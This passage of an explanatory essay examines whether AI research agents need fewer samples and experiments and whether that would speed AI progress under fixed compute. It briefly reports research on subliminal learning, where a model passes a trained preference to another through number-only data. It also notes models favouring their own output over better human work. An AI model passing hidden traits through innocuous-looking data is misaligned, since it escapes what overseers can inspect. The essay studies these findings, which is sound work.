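Suppose the tree has 100 programs and 400 visits in total. A program with no descendants gets a bonus of 0.1, and one with 18 descendants gets 0.01. If rank scores run evenly from 0 to 1, the program with no descendants can overtake the other even when it ranks up to about nine places lower. The search therefore moves on from a good program after building on it many times.

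Like FunSearch's selection rule, the formula does not depend on what a program does. A search usually has between 300 and 2,000 programs, and its score stops improving after 300 to 1,000.

### 128 guided programs against 1,000 independent ones

Aygün and colleagues compared ERA with independent sampling using five language models. Each ERA search produced 128 programs, while independent sampling produced 1,000. One task was to combine measurements of single cells from different laboratories, where differences between the laboratories can hide real biology. The other was to forecast flu. The table shows the best result from three experiments with each method.

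| Model | Cell data, independent (higher is better) | Cell data, ERA | Flu, independent (lower is better) | Flu, ERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.6306 | 0.6552 | 106.55 | 93.07 |
| Mistral Medium | 0.6129 | 0.6332 | 95.73 | 87.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.6502 | 0.6575 | 85.03 | 84.56 |
| GPT-5 | 0.6740 | 0.6671 | 78.04 | 74.55 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.6461 | 0.6641 | 92.39 | 72.70 |

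ERA did better in nine of the ten comparisons. Scores typically vary between experiments by about 0.01 on the cell task and about 1 on the flu task, so both Claude comparisons and GPT-5's cell comparison are close to ties. ERA did better in the other seven by more than this typical variation, although GPT-5's results varied more than the other models'.

If 128 guided programs reliably beat 1,000 independent ones, the gain from judgment, G, is at least about 8 for that score. Three experiments are too few to establish this precisely, and the saving in tokens would be smaller because guided prompts are longer. But the result is stronger evidence for feedback than most of the equal-budget comparisons on mathematical problems, because independent sampling usually lost despite having almost eight times as many tries.

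The advantage does not shrink steadily as models improve. It almost vanished with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but was largest on flu with Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose independent programs were worse than those of two other models. Aygün and colleagues attribute the exception on cell data to GPT-5's first attempts being so good that further search hardly helped.

### Better rules or better edits

ERA's comparison shows that building on earlier programs helps, but it doesn't show that ERA's formula for picking them is better than a simpler rule. *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning* (2025) addressed that question by separating a research agent's search policy, which is the rule for choosing which earlier attempt to continue, from its operators, which are the instructions for drafting, repairing and improving code.

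*ScienceFlow* (2026) reports that more advanced search policies brought only marginal benefits with the operators of AIDE, a tree-search agent for machine-learning contests. A better rule for choosing which solution to edit helps little if the model makes the same unhelpful edits to whichever solution it gets.

*FML-bench* (2026) reached a similar result with six agents on 18 machine-learning research tasks. A greedy agent, which always builds on its best version, as autoresearch does, nearly matched the best tree search, and both did much better than the other four. Greedy search tended to do well on tasks with many possible improvements, while tree search and evolution tended to do better where improvements were rare. An agent that started greedily and explored more widely once progress stalled beat all six.

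The same study found that agents that settled early on a direction and explored it in a focused way tended to get better final results. The variety of their solutions and the amount they spent on computing were not significantly associated with success. These are correlations, so an early good idea may have caused both the focus and the high score. Still, the findings are hard to reconcile with the view that trying more varied things matters most.

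A table in *MARS* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much the parts of an agent other than its language model can matter. It shows how often each agent's result was good enough for a medal on MLE-bench, a benchmark built from Kaggle contests. AIDE earned medals in 15.6 per cent of attempts with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 17.8 per cent with the newer Gemini 3 Pro, a difference within the margin of error. Another agent, Leeroo, reached 40.0 per cent with Gemini 3 Pro. Leeroo's figure comes from the public leaderboard and AIDE's from tests run for the paper, so differences in hardware or time may explain part of the gap. The two agents may also differ in both their operators and their search policies.

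### Choosing which ideas to try

Besides making small choices, such as how to edit a program, a scientist has to choose an approach. Aygün and colleagues tested different approaches by running ERA with 87 ideas for combining cell data, putting each idea in the prompt of its own search. They then scored the results on public benchmark datasets that the searches had not used.

| Source of the idea | Ideas tried | Beat every published method on the leaderboard |
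|---|---|---|
| Ten existing methods and one search without advice | 11 | 6 (55%) |
| Pairs of those 11, combined | 55 | 29 (53%) |
| Gemini Deep Research, which searches the literature | 9 | 4 (44%) |
| AI co-scientist, which generates hypotheses | 12 | 1 (8%) |

Of the 87 ideas, 40 (46 per cent) succeeded. But each search generated 500 programs and took about seven hours, so the 87 searches produced at least 43,500 programs. Counting one winner per successful search, fewer than one program in a thousand succeeded. Readers might therefore credit the system with excellent judgment or call it brute force, depending on whether they saw only the success rate for ideas or only the number of programs.

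ERA's best result shows how sampling volume and judgment work together. The researchers had asked ERA to implement BBKNN, a published method that matches similar cells across laboratories. At attempt 429 of 500, the search added a step from ComBat, another published method, to remove overall differences between laboratories before the matching. The combination scored 14 per cent higher than the best published method. The idea is easy to understand afterwards, and a specialist might have suggested it at the start, but ERA reached it only late in the search.

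This result led the researchers to combine methods deliberately. A language model explained the similarities and differences between two methods and gave ERA instructions for merging them. Of the 55 combinations, 24 did better than both of their source methods. If a combination were no better than its sources on average, it would be the best of the three about a third of the time, or in about 18 of the 55 cases. Combining methods therefore seems to have helped, but less than one might infer from the 29 programs that beat the leaderboard, because many of the source methods were already strong.

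Most of the successful ideas also came from people. The existing methods came from years of published research, and ERA contributed by implementing, tuning and merging them quickly. Fourteen of its strategies for forecasting COVID-19 admissions beat the ensemble forecast that US health authorities use as their standard. Ten of these combined models that other teams had submitted, and one was a new version of such a model.

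### Ranking hypotheses by tournament

The AI co-scientist, which supplied the least successful group of ideas for cell data, is a Google system that proposes scientific hypotheses. A laboratory test of a hypothesis can take months, so the system ranks its ideas before anyone tests them. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (2025) sets out the procedure in pseudocode:

1. One agent turns the scientist's goal into a research plan, and another generates hypotheses.
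2. The system picks two hypotheses to compare, favouring new ones and pairs with similar ratings.
3. The comparison has a winner, and both ratings change. They are Elo ratings, as in chess, so beating a higher-rated opponent earns more points.
4. The process continues until the system reaches its limits on ideas and on matches per idea.
5. The five highest-rated hypotheses go into the scientist's report.

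Comparing every pair of 100 hypotheses would take 4,950 matches. Matching ideas with similar ratings takes far fewer, because comparing an obvious leader with an obvious failure reveals little. The tournament also relies on volume, since it replaces expensive experiments with many comparisons that take little compute. Like the rough first test in an evaluation cascade, it saves laboratory work as long as it picks hypotheses better than chance.

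Laboratories have tested only a few of the system's hypotheses. A confirmation shows that the system can propose something true, which is valuable, but it is weak evidence that the ranking works. To measure the ranking, a laboratory would also have to test some low-rated hypotheses and compare the success rates. If it confirmed four of five top-rated hypotheses and four of five low-rated ones, the tournament ranking would have added nothing.

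ERA's experiment tested all 12 of the co-scientist's ideas for cell data that remained after the researchers had filtered the list by hand, and only one beat the leaderboard. If the source of an idea made no difference, a group of 12 would do this badly less than one time in a hundred. But the researchers had asked for ideas that differed from one another, which may have pushed the system towards less promising ones. Success at writing software may also be a poor guide to the quality of the co-scientist's hypotheses in biology.

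### Choosing what to find out

Some research questions have no score. A long list of correct measurements, for example, may explain very little about how a neural network works. *Kosmos* (Mitchener, Yiu et al., 2025) presents an AI scientist for autonomous discovery that combines literature searches and data analysis through a shared knowledge base. The system has reported both rediscoveries and new findings, but these successes cannot show how well it chooses leads without a count of the leads that came to nothing.

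*The Station* (Chung and Du, 2025) introduced Station, a simulated scientific community in which agents propose hypotheses, run experiments and read one another's papers. The agents choose what to study, without direction from a central program. They have since worked on mathematical constructions that a computer can score. For the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, they found new arrangements of 604 spheres, where AlphaEvolve had reached 593.

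Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, tested agents that had no score to guide them. They gave the agents the main questions from three recent machine-learning papers, without the answers or internet access. Each run had six agents, using models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and lasted 300 turns. The researchers had divided each paper's findings into 10 to 12 parts beforehand, and a language model judged how many of these parts appeared in the final report with supporting evidence. The language model agreed with an author of one of the papers on 64 of 66 sampled judgments.

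The comparison systems were The AI Scientist-v2, run with three different models, and a team of OpenAI's Codex agents under a central coordinator. All had as much total experiment time as Station.

| Question | Station | Codex team | The AI Scientist-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a game-playing network plan ahead? | 75.8% | 6.1% | 6.1–19.2% |
| Do a language model's outputs have a simple underlying structure? | 70.4% | 33.3% | 32.4–37.0% |
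| How do recurrent networks represent time? | 41.9% | 6.7% | 0.0–11.1% |
| Average | 62.7% | 15.4% | 14.4–20.6% |

Station had the same experiment time as the other systems, so its lead must come from something other than more experimenting. Better choice of experiments is a plausible explanation. On the planning question, the other systems often began by looking for the wrong things inside the network, which weakened their later experiments. On the question about outputs, they only described the structure they found, while Station's agents also investigated what it could be used for.

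Although the systems had equal experiment time, Station's six agents could spend many more tokens planning and discussing each experiment. They also used a mixture of models, while each comparison system ran on a single one. The planning paper appeared in 2025, so the models may have seen it in training. That cannot easily explain the gap, because the other systems used the same models and recovered few of the paper's findings.

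### Making agents persist

Du and Chung worried that agents would drift towards questions that are easy to answer, a habit known as the streetlight effect, so they added two safeguards. A supervisor agent holds the others to their chosen direction for at least 60 turns and rejects nearly all requests to switch. Every 50 turns, each agent must also review its own work as an outside expert would.

Without these two mechanisms, Station recovered 57.9 per cent of the findings on planning instead of 75.8 per cent. It recovered far fewer of the findings that depended on earlier ones. To show that a network plans, for example, an agent has to find where the network stores its plan, then alter the plan and see whether the network behaves differently. Agents without the mechanisms built on their earlier discoveries less often. They concentrated on finding more stored information and often failed to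 connect it to planning. Their projects were also shorter, averaging 55.5 turns instead of 67.

Some of the improvement probably came from giving each idea enough time. None of it came from better initial ideas, because the supervisor is not allowed to propose research directions. Autoresearch gives each change only five minutes to help before dropping it. This works when searching for better settings, but it would end most attempts at an explanation before they had produced anything.

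The agents still spent much of their effort on questions that a specialist found dull. One of the planning paper's authors rated 24 of their proposals from 1 to 5 and gave 18 of them a 1 or a 2, commenting that they dwelt on minor details. Those 24 were the proposals that did not overlap with the paper's findings, so weak ideas would make up a smaller share of all proposals. The ratings also reflect one person's taste, but they suggest that the agents recovered most of the findings partly by pursuing many directions, several of which were poor.

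### Recognizing a good result

Epoch AI has tested models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent against the standard Epoch expects of its employees. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six models and found that none met the employee standard.

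The models' weaknesses on research tasks were largely poor choices. They reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. Because of this preference, a language model that decides which experiment to continue or which hypothesis is best could favour ideas that resemble its own over ones that are more likely to be right.

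The best evidence on the other side comes from two questions that Du and Chung gave Station with no existing paper to check its answers against. One concerned subliminal learning, in which a model passes a trained preference, such as a liking for cats, to a second model through data made up only of numbers. The second model learns through an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. Station's agents found that the preference transferred best with a medium-sized adapter and did not transfer with a large one, although a larger adapter can learn more.

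The agents then investigated why. Most of the transferred preference depended on a few patterns in the adapter's early layers, which suggested that the later layers might be interfering. When the agents trained a large adapter in the early layers alone, the preference transferred again. Du and Chung know of no earlier report of this fix. Nief and colleagues had independently reported the first two findings, after the agents' training cutoff. Each experiment followed from the previous result, as it would if the agents were choosing well.

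The other question was why models that read images describe things that are not there. The agents found that halving the output of certain components in the last two layers raised the number of correct answers from 28 to 35 out of 40. Guo and colleagues had independently reported a similar remedy. Station ran once on each question. The agents chose the experiments, but Du and Chung read through the findings by hand to select the ones worth checking.

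## Whether fewer samples mean more research from the same compute

AI companies have a limited number of chips for experiments. If a smarter agent could get the same result from a fifth as many experiments, those chips should produce more research. The argument from falling sample counts to that conclusion has five premises:

1. Systems now need fewer samples for comparable results.
2. Better judgment by the models caused much of the fall.
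3. Total compute fell too, and did not just move into evaluation or reasoning.
4. The tasks resemble the experiments that limit AI research.
5. The saving survives when experiments become larger.

If all five premises hold, smarter agents get more progress from a fixed amount of experiment compute. Premise 5 is the weakest because it has the least direct evidence, and the conclusion does not follow without it.

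### Fewer samples, but not clearly less compute

Sample counts have fallen on at least a few much-studied problems. ShinkaEvolve used 150 samples for circle packing, far fewer than the thousands AlphaEvolve typically uses. The drop from FunSearch is larger, but those counts are for different problems, and some recent systems, such as TTT-Discover, still use tens of thousands of samples. Premise 1 is true often enough that the rest of the argument is worth considering.

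Premise 2 is true only in a weak form. When researchers changed the model but kept the method, the stronger model needed anywhere from a third as many samples to the same number. Most of the drop in sample counts must therefore have come from better search methods and from work that the counts leave out. This weakens the conclusion, because a better search method is a one-off gain that any model can use, while the argument depends on models needing fewer and fewer experiments as they improve.

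Premise 3 is hard to check because developers rarely publish their total compute. AlphaEvolve may use less evaluator time than FunSearch or far more, depending on how long each evaluation lasts. For an AI company, it also matters whether the work moved into the agent's thinking or into larger experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the compute that runs experiments and the compute that runs AI researchers as separate inputs, either of which can run short. Extra thinking before a long training run adds little to the total compute. But if the agent needs fewer runs only because each one now tests a hundred variants, the experiments may use as much compute as before.

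### One budget, three sizes of experiment

The benefit of needing fewer samples depends on how much compute each test uses. Running 100 GPUs for 100 hours provides 10,000 GPU-hours, enough for a million tests of 36 GPU-seconds, 1,000 tests of ten GPU-hours or ten tests of 1,000 GPU-hours. If better judgment raises the success rate from one candidate in 500 to one in 100, sample efficiency improves fivefold.

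| GPU time per test | Tests in the budget | Average GPU-hours per success | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 seconds | 1,000,000 | 5, falling to 1 | Virtually certain either way |
| 10 hours | 1,000 | 5,000, falling to 1,000 | 86%, rising to over 99.9% |
| 1,000 hours | 10 | 500,000, falling to 100,000 | 2%, rising to 10% |

With 36-second tests, the gain saves four GPU-hours per success, which hardly matters to anyone who wants a single good answer. With ten-hour runs, the lab can expect ten successes instead of two. With thousand-hour runs, the gain saves 400,000 GPU-hours per success, but the lab has only 10,000 and will probably still have no successes. For an even chance of at least one success in ten runs, about one candidate in 15 would have to succeed, which would take a gain of more than thirtyfold.

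The table applies the fivefold gain from the first run. A gain measured over hundreds of tests that each took little compute may not appear that early, because it often comes from building on earlier results, and ten runs provide few of them. In the ten-step problem described earlier, saving progress and attempting one step at a time cut the samples needed for even odds from 709 to 19. But with only ten samples, the step-by-step system must get every step right on its first attempt, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance. Ten independent attempts at the whole problem have about a 1 in 100 chance, roughly ten times higher.

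Ten runs also leave little room for repeats, since a lab that runs each experiment twice can try only five ideas. By contrast, a search with a million tests, each using little compute, can retest its best thousand candidates many times.

A model can use its prior knowledge before it gets any feedback, so that knowledge should carry over better to experiments that need a lot of compute. The most relevant evidence for such experiments is therefore how often a model succeeds on its first attempt. On mathematical problems, a newer GPT model did so more often than an older one, but it is unclear whether newer models have improved as much at guessing which change will make a neural network train better.

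### How much AI research resembles these tasks

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of a well-known AI forecast, describes a typical AI experiment as training a new model from scratch to see whether a change to the training process helped. Researchers call skill at choosing useful experiments "research taste", and even people known for it are often wrong. Circle packing is very different, because its test is exact and almost instant, and a packing that is good today will still be good on a bigger computer.

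Other parts of AI research have quick, reliable tests. AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent by timing candidate versions of a piece of code on real chips, without training a model for each one. Agents can also work on scaffolds, although evaluating those can be noisy.

A company could shift its effort towards work of this kind. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, expect companies with very capable coding agents to do so. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that AI progress has several possible routes and needs only one that avoids compute-heavy experiments. This is a reasonable answer to premise 4, but it is a different argument. The gain then depends on how much progress the routes that avoid such experiments can deliver, and sample counts on mathematical problems cannot measure that.

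The poor choices that leading models made in Epoch AI's tests of real research work are also some evidence against premise 4.

### Can better choices replace compute?

Premise 5 is part of a wider dispute about a "software intelligence explosion", a hypothetical feedback loop in which AI systems improve the algorithms used to build AI systems, and progress accelerates without additional chips. Forethought thinks limited compute may not prevent this, but sets out the opposing case in detail. According to that case, machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. Once those experiments are as efficient as possible, more researchers can't help much, and new ideas keep getting harder to find.

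A standard formula from economics makes this precise. Let K be the amount of compute and L the amount of thinking, with both equal to 1 today. If they matter equally, the speed of progress is

(½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ),

where ρ measures how easily one can replace the other. If ρ is negative and compute stays fixed, even unlimited thinking cannot raise the speed above 2^(−1/ρ) times today's. Epoch AI cited an estimate from American manufacturing that corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4. The ceiling is then about six times today's speed. With a ρ of −0.2, it is 32.

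Forethought considers a ceiling below ten implausible and thinks ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. Its main reason is that abundant, capable researchers could do things that have no counterpart in a factory, such as running smaller experiments, designing them better and stopping them early. Manufacturing estimates also measure the effect of adding workers, not of making them smarter. These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing estimates, but Forethought's preferred range rests on reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, in what it calls a rough research note. Forethought puts the chance of a software intelligence explosion, defined as a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year on existing hardware, at 10 to 40 per cent.

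Kokotajlo and Lifland, who wrote the AI 2027 scenario, rely more on research taste. They asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster their company would progress if everyone were as good as its best employee rather than its median one. The median answer was 6.25 times, including a factor of 3.25 from choosing experiments better. They also believe that AI could eventually choose experiments at least 1,000 times better than the best people. The survey is tiny, and the 1,000 figure is a judgment about abilities that nobody has observed. They acknowledge that their forecast relies substantially on intuition, and that some research loses most of its value when done with experiments that use less compute.

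The disagreement is sharpest over large experiments. Forethought points out that more efficient algorithms also make experiments cheaper, so a lab can run more of them on the same chips. A sceptic can reply that the useful experiments are those close in size to the company's largest training runs, which get no more numerous. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, write the number of such experiments as

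E = x × (research compute / training compute).

Here x measures how far researchers can extrapolate from small runs. If a run one-thousandth the size of the largest is informative enough, x is 1,000. More efficient algorithms increase what research compute and training compute can do by the same factor, so E doesn't change.

Whitfill and Wu use a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, so E is x/3. A lab that had to test every idea at full size would have enough compute for a third of one experiment. If runs a hundredth of the size were good enough, it would have enough for 33, and if runs a thousandth of the size were, 333. The lab's position in the budget table above therefore depends heavily on how well small experiments predict large ones.

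They then used data on OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute, which measures how strongly companies shift from people to compute as compute becomes relatively cheaper. Labour and compute can replace each other well if the elasticity is above 1, but each needs the other if it is below 1.

| What counts as the compute input | Elasticity | Meaning |
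|---|---|---|
| All research compute | 2.58 | Labour and compute replace each other easily |
| Number of near-frontier experiments | −0.10, indistinguishable from 0 | More labour is useless without more experiments |

These estimates cannot settle the question. The data cover only 27 company-years, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in every year. Because that assumption makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant, they say the second estimate "could be badly wrong." The first estimate fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated compute prices differently.

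Forethought's best argument against a strict bottleneck is historical. The largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments that this supply can support has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and Forethought says it has not. Perhaps researchers got better at extrapolating from small runs, which would mean that x rose. For premise 5 to hold, AI agents would have to raise x further or choose better among the few large runs available. Whitfill and Wu note that their conclusion about the feedback loop is the same for any fixed x.

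*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), a later economic model of the same feedback loop, also acknowledges that experiment compute could limit progress, but leaves this limit out of its calculations.

### What a fivefold saving would be worth

Epoch AI's Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case in which extra labour always helps somewhat, even with fixed compute. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at leading AI companies. In their model, adding AI researchers without adding compute therefore gives only a third of the benefit of increasing both. This cuts their estimates of the returns to research by a factor of three, to below 1, so the feedback loop dies out. Whitfill also co-wrote the study of four companies, so the two analyses are not independent.

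If compute has the same two-thirds weight, a saving in experiments that makes it five times as productive multiplies total research input by 5^(2/3), or about 2.9. Informal polls collected by Kokotajlo and Lifland suggest a smaller gain. In one, with 185 responses, the typical researcher expected ten times the compute to speed up their work by 1.2 to 2 times, which implies a speedup of at most about 1.6 times from a fivefold increase. In another, six AI safety researchers gave a median speedup of 1.18 times, which implies about 1.1 times for a fivefold increase. The people polled may do less compute-intensive work than researchers at the leading companies.

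So a real fivefold saving would be worth more if compute is a severe bottleneck. The two sides disagree mainly about whether better judgment can produce that saving. Whitfill and Wu model judgment as labour, and when their compute input is near-frontier experiments, adding labour hardly helps. Forethought expects better judgment to get more out of each experiment, which would have much the same effect as buying more chips.

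Some discoveries transfer to larger experiments, as Karpathy's training changes and ShinkaEvolve's formula for spreading work within a language model did. Those two cases do not show that a stronger agent's discoveries transfer more often than a weaker one's. ShinkaEvolve's formula transferred to a model five times larger, which is weak evidence about runs that use 1,000 times as much compute.

### Google DeepMind's account of its own pace

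There is also evidence from companies that use AI heavily in their research. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also found that AI was automating some parts of the work, with people still involved.

The company had automated much of its coding by then. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that AI writes more than 75 per cent of the lab's production code. About 88 per cent of code changes still needed repeated human guidance or contributions. Kokotajlo and Lifland distinguish between implementing experiments and selecting them, and these figures mostly concern implementation. The absence of a speed-up fits the view that choosing or running experiments is the bottleneck, though human review could also be causing delays.

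On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, was a major factor in the lab's recent gains. Faisal (2026) reports in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not go as far as claiming that the process runs on its own.

The two statements can both be true. Kavukcuoglu was speaking after the launch of four Gemini 4 models in five weeks, while the October report accompanied the first of them. AI could also have contributed a great deal without speeding up overall progress, if new improvements were becoming harder to find. But faster product launches don't necessarily mean faster discoveries. Google's parent company planned to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, and a lab with many more chips could improve faster without choosing experiments any better. Neither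 statement includes the number of experiments Google DeepMind runs for each improvement it adopts, and the argument depends on that number.

### Tests that would help

To test premise 2, researchers could run a 2023 model and a 2026 model in both FunSearch's older search loop and ShinkaEvolve's newer one, with the same evaluator and at least 20 runs of each combination. The problems should be new, because the 2026 model may have been trained on published solutions to old ones. If the 2026 model needed far fewer samples in both loops, much of the reduction would be due to the model.

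Testing premise 3 mostly requires disclosure. For each result, a developer could publish the number of samples, the number of tokens including hidden reasoning, the evaluator-hours and the chips used. The totals should include failed runs and abandoned problems. With those figures, anyone could check whether a lower sample count reduced total computing or only shifted it elsewhere.

For premise 5, Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each discovers. AI agents would suit this test well, because every budget could go to a copy of the same agent with the same starting knowledge. Running it with both a weaker and a stronger agent would show whether the stronger one's advantage grows or shrinks as experiments become scarcer.

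They also propose testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones. A modest version might test each of 50 changes, half chosen by a stronger agent and half by a weaker one, in runs of 10, 100 and 1,000 GPU-hours. That would use 55,500 GPU-hours, which would cost about $111,000 at $2 an hour. The runs would need to be repeated to account for random error, and even a run of 1,000 GPU-hours is much smaller than a leading company's largest. Ho and Whitfill point out that only an organisation with enough compute for a frontier training run can test whether a discovery works at that scale.

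The leading companies could provide much of this evidence from their own records. For each size of experiment, they could publish how many they ran, whether people or AI chose them, and how many successful changes still helped in the final training run. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), recommends better access to such indicators but warns that new data may not settle the wider dispute, because people with different assumptions will read the same figures differently. Forecasters could reduce this problem by stating beforehand what share of small-scale successes they expect to still help at full size.
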